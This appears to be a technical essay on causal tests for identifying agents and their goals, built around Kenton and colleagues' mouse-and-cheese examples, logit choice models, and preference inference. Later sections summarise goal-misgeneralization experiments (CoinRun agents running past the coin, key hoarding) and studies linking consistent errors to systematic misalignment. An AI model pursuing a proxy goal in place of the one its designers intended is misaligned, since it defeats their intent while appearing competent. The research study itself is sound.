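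### From edges to a game graph

A variable is a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism and a utility if one runs out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or in a chain. For the cheese-seeking mouse, these rules recover the graph $D \rightarrow X \rightarrow U$, where $D$ is a decision, $X$ a chance node and $U$ a utility. A mouse with an inborn reflex to turn right does not respond to any change, so its graph has three chance nodes and no agent.

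The labels don't show whether an agent seeks or avoids an outcome. A mouse that avoided cheese would respond to the same changes as one that sought it, and the procedure would label $U$ as its utility too.

One can also start from a game graph and predict the responses. Kenton and colleagues do this by adapting a criterion that Koller and Milch developed for games. Roughly, the decision rule at $D$ should respond to the mechanism of $Y$ if knowing how $Y$ comes about would tell the agent something about the utilities it can affect, beyond what it already observes when it chooses. Suppose the mouse could see the cheese before moving. The best rule would then be to head towards the cheese if $p$ is above one half and away from it if $p$ is below, and $q$ would make no difference. An experimenter who moved the cheese around and found that the rule stayed the same would therefore have no evidence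 against the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese. To test that hypothesis, they would have to change the ice.

### What the correctness proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure returns the true game graph if the system satisfies five assumptions. In plain words, they are:

1. If you link each decision to those of the same agent's utilities that it can affect, the links join all of that agent's decisions and utilities into one cluster. The cluster contains at least one of each and nothing that belongs to another agent.
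2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent best-responds in every situation where it might have to decide. The agents therefore play a subgame perfect equilibrium.
3. Each agent ranks its decision rules in a fixed order, and when several are equally good, it picks the one that comes first.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges running into them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, as long as the dependence is deterministic.

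The proof must first recover the object-level arrows. These are ordinary causal arrows, except for those into decisions, which stand for information. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, so they can impose a decision rule that uses everything the agent observes. Under that rule, the information arrows show up as ordinary causal ones.

The next step is to show that the procedure finds every decision. Because each agent's decisions and utilities form a cluster, any decision $D$ can affect some utility $U$ of the same agent. The experimenter rewires the variables between them to pass on the value of $D$ unchanged, so that $U$ is 1 if $D$ is 1 and 0 if $D$ is 0. For the mouse, this means setting $p$ and $q$ to 1. A best-responding agent then chooses $D = 1$. If the experimenter reverses the last step, so that $U$ is 1 if $D$ is 0, the agent changes its decision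 rule, even when everything that depends on $U$ has been cut off. If the experimenter instead cuts off everything that depends on $D$, all decision rules become equally good. The agent then chooses the first in its fixed order whether or not the last step is reversed, so the response vanishes. The edge is terminal because the response persists after the first cut and vanishes after the second. The same argument shows that the procedure finds every utility.

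The proof that nothing else gets labelled a decision relies directly on the assumption that only decisions have terminal edges running into them. This looks like assuming the conclusion, though the assumption can be read more charitably as a definition, on which anything that adapts for the sake of its consequences counts as a decision. The theorem therefore gives no independent protection against calling something a decision when it isn't one.

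To see that the procedure labels only utilities as utilities, suppose $W$ is not a utility, and that the experimenter has cut off everything that depends on it and fixed all the other mechanisms. Changing the mechanism of $W$ can then change only $W$ itself, so every decision rule keeps the same expected utility. A best-responding agent that breaks ties in a fixed order therefore has no reason to change its rule, and there is no terminal edge. Since each agent has its own cluster, the procedure also assigns decisions and utilities to the right agents.

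Kenton and colleagues think the assumption about clusters is the most likely to exclude cases of interest. It fails, for instance, when a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences and has to learn them by watching the person. The robot and the person share a utility, so the procedure counts them as one agent. To take an invented example, it would also count a person who plays chess by post and grows tomatoes as two agents if neither hobby affected the other. Kenton and colleagues accept this because no experiment could show whether one agent or two had made the decisions. The assumption also excludes cases where an agent's choices affect only someone else's utility.

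Freely changing what actions lead to is harder in practice. In a simulation, the experimenter can make the cheese appear wherever the mouse isn't. But it would be hard to make a real company's profits fall whenever it sells more, and to ensure the company knows this before it sets its prices. Kenton and colleagues see the best prospects for automating their method where experiments are cheap, as in software.

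### How much of this depends on best responses

The assumption that agents always best-respond is very strong, because it covers every combination of mechanisms, however bizarre, and even situations that never arise. Kenton and colleagues need it to cover those situations because an agent that merely plays its part in a Nash equilibrium could plan anything for them without lowering its expected utility. For example, if the first warehouse robot always moves quickly, the second robot's plan for what to do after a slow move could change for no reason, and the experimenter would mistake the change for a response.

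However, the proof uses best responses for two different purposes. It shows that the procedure finds a decision by assuming that the agent responds in one extremely easy case, where one action gives 1, the other gives 0, and nothing else matters. It shows that the procedure finds nothing false by assuming that the agent never responds when nothing is at stake, under any setting of the mechanisms.

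Agents that are far from optimal can meet both demands. One example is the mouse that picks the better side only 80% of the time, provided it tosses a fair coin when the sides are equally good. It heads right with probability 0.8 when $\Delta$ is positive, 0.2 when $\Delta$ is negative and 0.5 when $\Delta$ is zero. So it responds to the ice and the cheese, and it stops responding at $p = 1/2$ and $q = 1/2$, just like the perfect mouse. The procedure gives the correct graph even though this mouse's regret is 0.08 in the original conditions.

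Conversely, the procedure can miss an optimal mouse that breaks ties differently. Suppose a mouse heads for the side where the cheese usually is whenever both moves are equally good. At $p = 1/2$ this doesn't reduce its chance of getting the cheese, since it ends up on a random side whichever way it heads. But its decision rule responds to $q$ even after the experimenter has cut the link between heading and position. The edge from the cheese distribution therefore isn't terminal, and the procedure finds neither a decision nor a utility, although the mouse's regret is zero everywhere. (Both mouse examples are worked out from the definitions.) Here the assumption about ties matters more than the assumption about best responses.

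Kenton and colleagues give much weaker conditions under which the procedure detects a decision, if false positives are acceptable. The variables must include the utility, or something through which the decision affects it, and this variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must be able to change mechanisms in ways that change which policy is best, and the changes must reach the agent in a form that its policy can respond to. The policy need not be optimal before or after the change.

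Detection therefore depends mostly on the agent's responsiveness, while best responses and fixed tie-breaking guarantee that the procedure recovers the exact graph. If the procedure labels cheese as the mouse's utility, that is good evidence that the mouse adapts to get cheese. But it is little evidence that the mouse gets as much cheese as it could, because the theorem assumes optimality and the mouse with regret would have produced the same result. Other suboptimal policies can make the procedure fail completely.

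### What counts as being able to adapt

Whether a policy "can respond" depends on what may change and how quickly, so Kenton and colleagues generally count a thermostat or a frozen policy as an agent only together with the process that created it.

Frozen policies are easy to misjudge because their behaviour can change while their decision rule stays the same. Suppose someone trains a program to play the mouse's game with the cheese in view, then freezes it. If the cheese moves to the left, the program goes left because its rule is still "head towards the cheese", although it looks as though it has adapted. If the ice changes so that the program usually slips, it still heads towards the cheese and gets it only a quarter of the time. Training on the changed ice would have produced the opposite rule.

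A language model with fixed weights is a less clear case. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* (2023) that people can teach such models some things in the prompt. Suppose a model plays the mouse's game in text, and it starts heading away from the cheese when the prompt explains that the ice now usually carries it the wrong way. If the prompt is part of what the model observes, its decision rule hasn't changed, because the rule is a fixed function from prompts to moves. But we could also treat the prompt as the experimenter's way of telling the model about a mechanism intervention, and the decision rule as how the model plays after reading it. On that view, the rule has changed, and the model can be an agent without any retraining.

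The second way of drawing the line seems better. One could also describe a person as a fixed function from everything they have seen and heard to what they do, and nobody concludes from this that people can't adapt. But this way of drawing it requires the experimenter to specify what the model is shown and for how long. If the experimenter clears the context after every round and doesn't mention the ice, the model can't adapt to it. And a model that adapts when the prompt announces a change might not adapt when the only evidence of that change is its own results over twenty rounds. The procedure would then find an edge in one experiment but not in the other.

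Including the creation process has the opposite problem, because it makes the test for agency very easy to pass. In a comment on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, and so reflects an "agentic decision by evolution". By this standard, even the mouse with the inborn right turn could be part of an agent, if its ancestors acquired the reflex because cheese was usually on the right. But evolution does this adapting, over many generations, so classifying the mouse this way doesn't help predict what it will do when the cheese moves tomorrow. Everitt was also interested in a narrower notion of "proper agents", which don't merely inherit their agency from whatever made them. He thought humans would qualify,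 because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite. He described these thoughts as half-developed.

### How labels depend on the chosen variables

If a utility is missing from the variables, the procedure instead labels the variables that directly affect it as utilities. Suppose an experimenter records where the mouse heads and where it ends up, but not the cheese, which is mostly on the right. The mouse responds to the ice, but stops responding when its heading no longer affects its position. Because nothing in the model depends on position, the edge from the iciness is terminal. The experimenter will conclude that the mouse wants to be on the right-hand square.

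Leaving out a decision has a similar effect. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint, which determines the thermometer, which determines whether the reading is correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, since a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If the modeller leaves out correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility, because the designer now seems to choose the blueprint to get that kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable, and conclude that labels such as "decision" and "utility" have meaning only relative to a choice of variables.

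This is less of a problem for the thermometer than for the mouse. All three descriptions of the thermometer are true at their own level of detail, but the mouse doesn't want to be on the right-hand square, as moving the cheese would show. An observer testing a given utility should therefore include among the variables both that utility and any rival goals that tend to occur with it, such as the square or the second mouse. A terminal edge shows only that the agent values something for its own sake relative to the variables listed.

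### Learning, levels and degrees

The procedure compares the decision rules that agents settle on before and after a change, but does not model how they learn the new ones. It also assumes that the experimenter knows which variables are object-level and which are mechanisms. Carey doubted that one could make this division for a physical system, and suspected that there is no objectively right answer to what counts as a policy. In his view, the definition illustrates the difficulty of identifying agents more than it provides a method for doing so.

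Everitt replied that the division arises naturally when a situation repeats, and that the paper should perhaps have given more prominence to the appendix that shows this. The appendix describes a program that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first, so the reward mechanism affects the second policy. If we drop the first round from the graph, a direct arrow remains from the reward mechanism to the policy. Kenton and colleagues then merge the mechanisms of the two rounds. Setting a merged mechanism means setting it in both rounds, while observing it means observing it in the second. This leaves one choice, one reward and a terminal edge between their mechanisms, so the procedure labels the choice a decision and the reward its utility.

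This answer works well for situations that repeat many times with a learner that eventually settles down. It helps less with a company that merges once, or with two competitors that keep adjusting to each other and never settle. Roman Leventov raised another problem in the discussion under the post by Kenton and colleagues. People and other agents that can reflect may change their policy because of a single event, and others who know this will take it into account. There would then be arrows from object-level variables to mechanisms, which the framework doesn't allow. The algorithm does at least stop with an error if it finds such an arrow.

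Running time is another obstacle. Replying to a commenter, Kenton estimated, without having considered it in detail, that it grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow this way, but each pair may need a test at every setting of the other variables. Ten variables with two values each make 90 ordered pairs, and each pair has 256 settings of the other eight. Mechanisms like $p$ can take infinitely many values, so nobody could test them all. Kenton suggested using fewer, coarser variables. He expected that this could change the number of agents and the labels, but not whether the procedure finds any agency at all. He had no results to support this.

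Everitt thought a program that lists all the agents in an environment was not possible, "at least not yet". He saw the experiment's main value in the fact that one could run it in principle, which makes claims about agents precise. That is a fair defence of the definition, but an experiment that nobody runs provides no evidence about any actual system. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, published later, is more cautious than the original abstract and limits the claim to discovering the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

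The procedure also doesn't distinguish degrees of agency. It draws the same edge for a mouse whose probability of heading right falls from 0.51 to 0.50 when the cheese moves as for one that switches sides completely. MacDermott and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the original paper, agree that adaptation comes in degrees. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, by intervening on different timescales, and how effectively, by comparing its performance with and without an intervention. They also suggest recording which changes to its environment and utility it adapts to. But an experimenter using these measures would still have to decide how large a difference in behaviour warrants an edge, because with a finite number of rounds the mouse's observed frequencies will nearly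 always differ slightly between two values of $q$.

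## How suboptimal policies mislead the test when one agent decides

The proof that the procedure recovers the right graph assumes an agent that best-responds whatever the experimenter does. Real agents fall short of this, but some pass the test anyway, and those that fail aren't always the worst performers. The mice below are invented, and their results follow from Kenton and colleagues' definitions. Unless stated otherwise, the ice stays at $p = 0.75$ and the experimenter moves the cheese from mostly right ($q = 0.9$) to mostly left ($q = 0.1$).

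### Mice that the test misses

A mouse that learned long ago to head right may now do so out of habit. Like the mouse with an inborn reflex, it behaves optimally at $q = 0.9$ but doesn't change when the cheese moves, so the procedure finds no agent. That seems correct for the reflex, but the mouse with the habit may want cheese as much as ever. Suppose it needs 500 rounds after the cheese moves to drop the habit. An experimenter who measures its decision rule after 100 rounds misses both the decision and the utility, while one who waits for 1,000 rounds finds both. The experimenter is supposed to wait until the mouse has finished learning, but can easily mistake a slowly changing habit for the end of learning.

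Another mouse runs to whichever side is more likely to have the cheese and ignores the ice. At $p = 0.75$ this is optimal wherever the cheese is, so the mouse has no regret before or after the cheese is moved. Its rule also responds to the cheese's location, which gives an edge from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. But at $p = 1/2$ the mouse still runs towards the cheese, even though its direction makes no difference and the response should disappear. The edge therefore loses its terminal label, and since no other edge runs into the decision rule, the procedure identifies no agent.

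An optimal mouse can fail too if it breaks ties at random, picking one of two equally good moves and sticking to it. At $p = 1/2$, the experimenter measures the mouse's rule with the cheese mostly on the right, moves the cheese, lets the mouse settle again, and remeasures the rule. The two rules differ by chance half the time. When they do, the experimenter mistakes the difference for a response to the cheese's new position and removes a label that should have stayed. With five such comparisons, the probability of at least one chance difference is 97%.

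Kenton and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that agents break ties in a fixed order. An experimenter can also deal with it by letting many mice settle in each condition. About half will go left and half right wherever the cheese is, so the two distributions match. A mouse that chooses at random every round doesn't cause this problem, because its decision rule is 50:50 in both conditions.

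### Responses that are hard to detect

Many models of imperfect choice make better actions more likely but not certain. In the logit version, the mouse heads right with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is again the advantage of heading right and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. A mouse with $\beta = 0$ tosses a coin, and one with a very large $\beta$ almost always picks the better side.

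At $\beta = 2$, the mouse heads right 69% of the time when $q = 0.9$ and 31% of the time when $q = 0.1$. Whenever $\Delta$ is zero, it heads right 50% of the time, so its responses vanish when they should. It passes the test, although it loses 0.12 per round relative to the best policy. A mouse with $\beta = 0.1$ would also pass given unlimited data, but its probability of heading right only falls from 51% to 49% as $q$ goes from 0.9 to 0.1.

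Suppose the experimenter accepts a 5% risk of seeing a change where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the mouse heads right with probability $\pi_1$ in one condition and $\pi_2$ in the other, the usual approximation for the number of rounds needed in each is

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{\pi_1(1-\pi_1) + \pi_2(1-\pi_2)}{(\pi_1 - \pi_2)^2}.$$

This comes to about 23 rounds for the mouse with $\beta = 2$ and about 9,800 for the mouse with $\beta = 0.1$. If the experimenter ran only 23 rounds per condition with the second mouse, they would detect its response about 5% of the time, hardly more often than they would falsely detect one in a mouse that never responds.

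For weak responses like this one, the test needs roughly $15.7 / (\beta\Delta)^2$ rounds, so a larger $\Delta$ shortens it. If the experimenter removes the ice and puts the cheese on one side with certainty, $\Delta$ goes from 1 to −1 instead of from 0.40 to −0.40, and about 1,570 rounds are enough.

Large interventions matter even more for a mouse that ignores small differences. Suppose it heads right unless left is better by more than 0.5. At $p = 0.75$, left is never better by more than 0.5, even if the cheese is always on the left, so no number of rounds will reveal a response. But if the experimenter removes the ice, left is better by 0.8 at $q = 0.1$, and the mouse switches. The full procedure would find this switch because it tries every setting, but an experimenter with time for only a few settings could easily miss it.

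Noise can also remove correct labels, since one apparent response after the link is cut is enough to make an edge look non-terminal. Suppose the experimenter makes fourteen independent comparisons with the link cut, each at the 5% level. Even if the mouse never responds, there is a 51% chance that at least one comparison comes out significant. Adding more comparisons makes a wrong result more likely, unless the experimenter uses a stricter threshold for each one. An even better approach is to decide in advance how small a response counts as no response, and to run enough rounds to rule out anything larger.

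### Why regret doesn't predict the result

The cheese-avoiding mouse does as badly as possible and still passes, because the labels don't show whether it is trying to get cheese or avoid it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness has the same problem, and they suggest giving the result a negative sign if the agent does worse than random choice. The mouse gets cheese in 30% of rounds, while choosing by coin toss would get it in 50%, so its result is negative. The sign describes what the mouse achieves, but the mouse might still want cheese and always choose badly.

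| Mouse | Heads right at $q=0.9$ / $q=0.1$ | Regret at $q=0.9$ / $q=0.1$ | Result of the test | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads right from habit | 100% / 100% | 0 / 0.40 | No agent | Misses the decision and the utility |
| Runs to the likelier side, ignores ice | 100% / 0% | 0 / 0 | An edge, but not a terminal one; no agent | Misses the decision and the utility |
| Settles ties at random | 100% / 0% | 0 / 0 | Usually no agent, if few mice settle in each condition | Removes a true label |
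| Logit, $\beta = 2$ | 69% / 31% | 0.12 / 0.12 | Correct graph | None |
| Logit, $\beta = 0.1$ | 51% / 49% | 0.20 / 0.20 | Correct graph, given enough rounds | Usually misses the response in a short experiment |
| Ignores differences up to 0.5 | 100% / 100% | 0 / 0.40 | No agent, unless the ice changes too | Misses the response to moderate changes |
| Always avoids cheese | 0% / 100% | 0.40 / 0.40 | Correct graph | Leaves out the sign of the goal |

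The two mice with no regret in either condition both fail, while the mouse with the most regret passes.

### Four explanations for poor performance

A mouse that gets less cheese than it could might have false beliefs, lack skill, choose inconsistently over time, or want something else. Observed choices often fit all four explanations, but each predicts a different response to some further experiment.

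The experimenter can test for a false belief by informing the agent. The mouse that ignores the ice behaves exactly like a mouse that wants cheese and believes it never slips. The second mouse believes that heading right gains it $2q - 1$, whatever $p$ really is. The experimenter could set $p$ to 0.25 and let the mouse that ignores the ice repeatedly watch other mice slide the wrong way. If it then starts heading away from the cheese, it had a false belief. If it keeps running at the cheese, it may like running at cheese, or it may not have understood. A separate game in which the mouse earns some other reward for predicting where it will end up would help distinguish these two explanations.

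To test for lack of skill, the experimenter can make the task easier. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a precise way to do this for agents that navigate by following written instructions. When the agent makes an error, the method replaces the faulty output with the correct one and lets the agent continue from there. If the run succeeds, the error caused the failure. If correcting any one of several errors leads to success, the method attributes the failure to the earliest.

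The same intervention can help distinguish lack of skill from a different goal. If a mouse takes a wrong turn, an experimenter can move it to the right path. A mouse that made a mistake will then carry on to the cheese, provided the rest of the route is easy, but a mouse that wants something else will turn back when it can. The help shouldn't also make the task less tiring, because a skilled but lazy mouse would also do better on a shorter path.

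Long tasks complicate this because an agent can have the right overall goal but the wrong goal for one step. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) sorts the failures of language-model agents into four kinds: setting the wrong local target, missing information, letting an obstacle displace a correctly represented goal, and failing to check the work. An observer who watched only a few steps could mistake a wrong local target for a different overall goal. Correcting the step and watching whether the agent returns to the main task would be more informative.

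### Noise, temptation and ignorance

If an agent chooses inconsistently because of noise, increasing the difference in utility between its options should make it choose the better one more often. Tripling the cheese's value raises the probability that the mouse with $\beta = 2$ picks the better side from 69% to 92%.

Temptation works differently. In one model, a form of hyperbolic discounting, an agent divides the value of a reward by $1 + d$ if the reward is $d$ days away. Offered 100 dollars today or 110 tomorrow, it compares 100 with 55 and takes the money today. Offered 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 in 31, it compares about 3.23 with 3.44 and prefers to wait. But when the thirtieth day arrives, it changes its mind and takes the 100. Multiplying all the amounts by ten doesn't alter these preferences, and if the agent's choices are also noisy, the larger amounts make it give in more reliably.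 To detect temptation, the experimenter should therefore vary the delay as well as the stakes.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this kind of inconsistency, along with false beliefs and logit noise, into a program that infers preferences. Their agents walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. She is "naive", meaning she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth has similar preferences but is "sophisticated". She knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

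The program of Evans and colleagues uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, given the agent's path. In one example, the agent eats doughnuts on two occasions out of three. A model without time inconsistency explains this as a preference for doughnuts, with the third occasion due to noise. The program instead gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, because the agent took Beth's detour on the third occasion.

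The researchers also asked 50 people about the same three episodes, and 54% thought that the agent preferred the cafe. They give a margin of 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. If each person gave one answer, 7 points is only about one standard error, and the 95% margin should be nearly 14. Because the agent was fictional, agreement with human judges shows that the inference is natural but not that it is correct. Evans and colleagues themselves call for other standards of evaluation.

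False beliefs make the problem harder. If Beth's route leads past a closed noodle shop, she might have been avoiding doughnuts, or wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such paths without telling them what the agent knew, false beliefs and ordinary preferences were more popular explanations than temptation. An experimenter could tell Beth that the noodle shop is closed before she sets out. If she still takes the long way round, she isn't doing it to get noodles.

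The program works only because it covers a limited range of planners. For instance, it includes no planner that reliably picks the worst option, so the possibility that Beth hates the cafe never arises. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Limiting the planners is a much weaker assumption than optimality, but the conclusions still depend on it.

An observer who chooses the right problems can sometimes learn exactly what an imperfect agent values. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers a person who makes a series of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, and an observer who wants to know how the person trades off two kinds of mistake. More uncertain problems make the trade-off easier to identify, even if the person decides suboptimally. Intuitively, nearly everyone decides a clear-cut case the same way, so such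 cases reveal little about the trade-off. Measuring a trade-off therefore requires close decisions, and an experimenter who also wants to detect a weak response needs a second set of conditions with large differences in payoff.

Repeating the same problem helps to separate consistent errors from inconsistent ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question from language models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced. They split the models' errors into bias, the part that stays the same across samples, and variance, the part that changes. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models tended to be more consistent on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones.

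Ignorance can produce bias as well as variance in an agent's errors. A pupil who never learned long division may get the same wrong answer every time while trying hard to get it right. Bias alone therefore doesn't show that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, although Hägele and colleagues associate it with systematic misalignment.

The variance share can also be simply the agent's success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $r$, and we measure error as the squared distance from success, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The expected error is $1 - r$, which is the sum of the squared bias, $(1-r)^2$, and the variance, $r(1-r)$, so the share due to variance is $r$. Hägele and colleagues use an error of this form for coding tasks, where each program either passes or fails each test. Over many tests, the share becomes an average success rate that gives more weight to the tests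 the model usually fails. A high share shows that the model can often do what it sometimes fails to do, but a low share could reflect either a lack of skill or a different goal.

### Pulling apart goals that coincided

To test whether an agent is pursuing a goal other than the given one, the experimenter has to find conditions in which the two goals require different actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. The researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the program generally ran past it to the end, still dodging competently.

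This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training. The reward was correct, but during training the agent earned as much of it by running to the end as by going for the coin.

To check whether the trained program ignored the coin, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a program that couldn't detect the coin would miss it. The trained program missed it less often, so the coin probably had some influence on its behaviour, and saying that its only goal is to go right is a slight exaggeration.

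Whether the coin counts as the utility depends on what we count as the agent. Training adapts to where the coins are. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the program became much more likely to go for it. The training process and the program together therefore look like an agent with the coin as its utility. But the program produced by the original training mostly runs to the right wherever the coin is. An observer who tested the whole process and applied the result to the finished program would predict its behaviour wrongly.

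There was always a wall at the right-hand end, so the program could have been seeking the wall or just heading right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the program ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so it was heading right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, assigned its highest values just before the wall, so inferring the program's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

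In another game, the program earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the program went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys had become something like an end in itself rather than just a means of opening chests. Terminal edges are meant to capture this distinction.

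Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to distinguish a wrong goal from lost skill. They ask whether a path is more probable coming from an agent heading for some goal or from a "device" that follows arbitrary rules. On a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square came from an agent, and 0.07 for a path that got stuck. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. It also requires a list of possible goals and a model of how agents pursue them, so it still needs the assumptions about planners that Evans and colleagues had to make.

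### Which goal the agent learns

Some of these failures are only failures from the designer's point of view. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, but its training had given it no way to tell whether colour or shape mattered. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result in smaller mazes. It also notes that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. Reaching the gem is therefore weak evidence of skill, and the study plots preference and capability separately.

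Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes. Most of the agents were trained on one object and then on a second. Each agent was tested in 276 mazes, each with a different pair of objects. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, so the preference for colour in the yellow gem result doesn't reflect a general rule. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked.

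These preferences were fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the probability of choosing one object over another depended on the difference in their scores, as in the logit rule. In about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. That makes it unlikely that the agents were just wandering in unfamiliar mazes. But this measure only captures the direction of the preference, so it wouldn't distinguish an agent that chose an object 51% of the time from one that always chose it.

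The number of situations that must separate two goals before training favours the right one varies across experiments. In CoinRun, placing coins at random in 2% of levels made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) instead varied how widely the coins were spread, and found that placing them anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the program to go for coins everywhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied three maze games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. With standard training, one game needed only about 1% of levels to distinguish the goals, while the other two needed about 10%.

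They also prove that a few training levels where the two goals conflict may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the goals conflict in a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then scores, on average, at most $\alpha$ below the best possible score. If training stops once the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of that score, and $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, it may stop at this policy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for goals that never conflict in training, where even a perfectly optimal agent may have the wrong one. Both results show that the wrong goal is possible, not that it is likely. Which goal an agent learns depends on factors the theorems leave out, such as the salience of shapes.

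Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this by training on levels where the agent's regret is high. If a mouse always runs to the corner, an adversary looking for high regret will move the cheese out of the corner. In their experiments, the agent usually learned the right goal this way, even when distinguishing levels were too rare for standard training to work.

An observer could use the same idea to test a finished agent, by searching for conditions in which it does worst on the utility it supposedly maximises. Those conditions should reveal a different goal, but they would also reveal false beliefs and lack of skill, so the observer would still need the experiments above to tell these apart. The search also requires a good estimate of the best attainable score. In the game with keys and chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated this from the agent's best score so far on each level. The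 agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so they underestimated its regret there. With this estimate, their most flexible adversary did worse than standard training.

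## Simultaneous games: when optimal play does not respond to one's own payoff

When an experimenter moves the cheese, nothing else in the mouse's environment responds. In a game, changing one player's payoff may also change what the other player does, and the effects of these two changes on the first player's best choice can cancel out. A player can then optimise perfectly without changing its behaviour when its own payoff changes.

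Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row does better if their choices match, and Column does better if they differ. In the version below, the first number in each cell is Row's payoff in cents, the second is Column's, and $x$ is a number above 40 that the experimenter sets.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $x$, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

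Suppose for now that utility is just money. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If Row plays Top and Column plays Left, Column does better by switching to Right. Row then does better by switching to Bottom, Column by switching back to Left, and Row by switching back to Top. So in equilibrium both players randomise, which is a best response for a player only if that player's two actions have the same expected utility.

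Let $t$ be the probability that Row plays Top and $l$ the probability that Column plays Left. Row's advantage from playing Top is

$$\Delta_R = [xl + 40(1-l)] - [40l + 80(1-l)] = xl - 40,$$

and Column's advantage from playing Left is

$$\Delta_C = [40t + 80(1-t)] - [80t + 40(1-t)] = 40 - 80t.$$

Setting both to zero gives $l = 40/x$ and $t = 1/2$. So Row plays Top half the time whatever $x$ is, while Column plays Left less often as $x$ rises, from half the time at $x = 80$ to an eighth of the time at $x = 320$.

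Row's mix stays the same because it has to make Column indifferent, and Column's payoffs haven't changed. The higher $x$ raises Row's expected utility only from 60 to 75, because Column now avoids the cell with the large prize.

### Holding the other player fixed

Suppose an experimenter raises $x$, announces it to both players, waits for them to settle into the new equilibrium, and finds that Row plays as before. This doesn't show that Row is indifferent to its payoff. The experimenter might even conclude that each player is pursuing the other's payoff, because raising Row's payoff changes only Column's behaviour, and raising Column's payoff at bottom-left from 80 to 320 changes only Row's, from Top half the time to Top seven-eighths of the time.

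The experimenter can avoid this problem by fixing Column's strategy. If Column plays Left half the time and $x$ is 320, Top is worth 180 to Row and Bottom is worth 60, so Row should always play Top. If $x$ is 44 instead, Top is worth only 42, so Row should always play Bottom. The procedure of Kenton and colleagues avoids the problem because it holds the other player's decision rule fixed, along with other mechanisms.

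The mix the experimenter fixes for Column also matters. If Column plays Left an eighth of the time, Row is indifferent at $x = 320$, so nothing Row does there counts against the hypothesis that it wants money. Row also has to know that Column won't adapt. The experimenter could replace Column with a program that plays Left half the time, and tell Row so.

Leaving both players free would also violate the correctness proof's assumption that agents break ties in a fixed order. When Row plays Top half the time, Column is indifferent between all its mixes. If Column broke ties in a fixed order, it would choose the same mix at $x = 80$ as at $x = 320$, but equilibrium requires one half in the first case and one eighth in the second. Holding Column's rule fixed avoids this problem.

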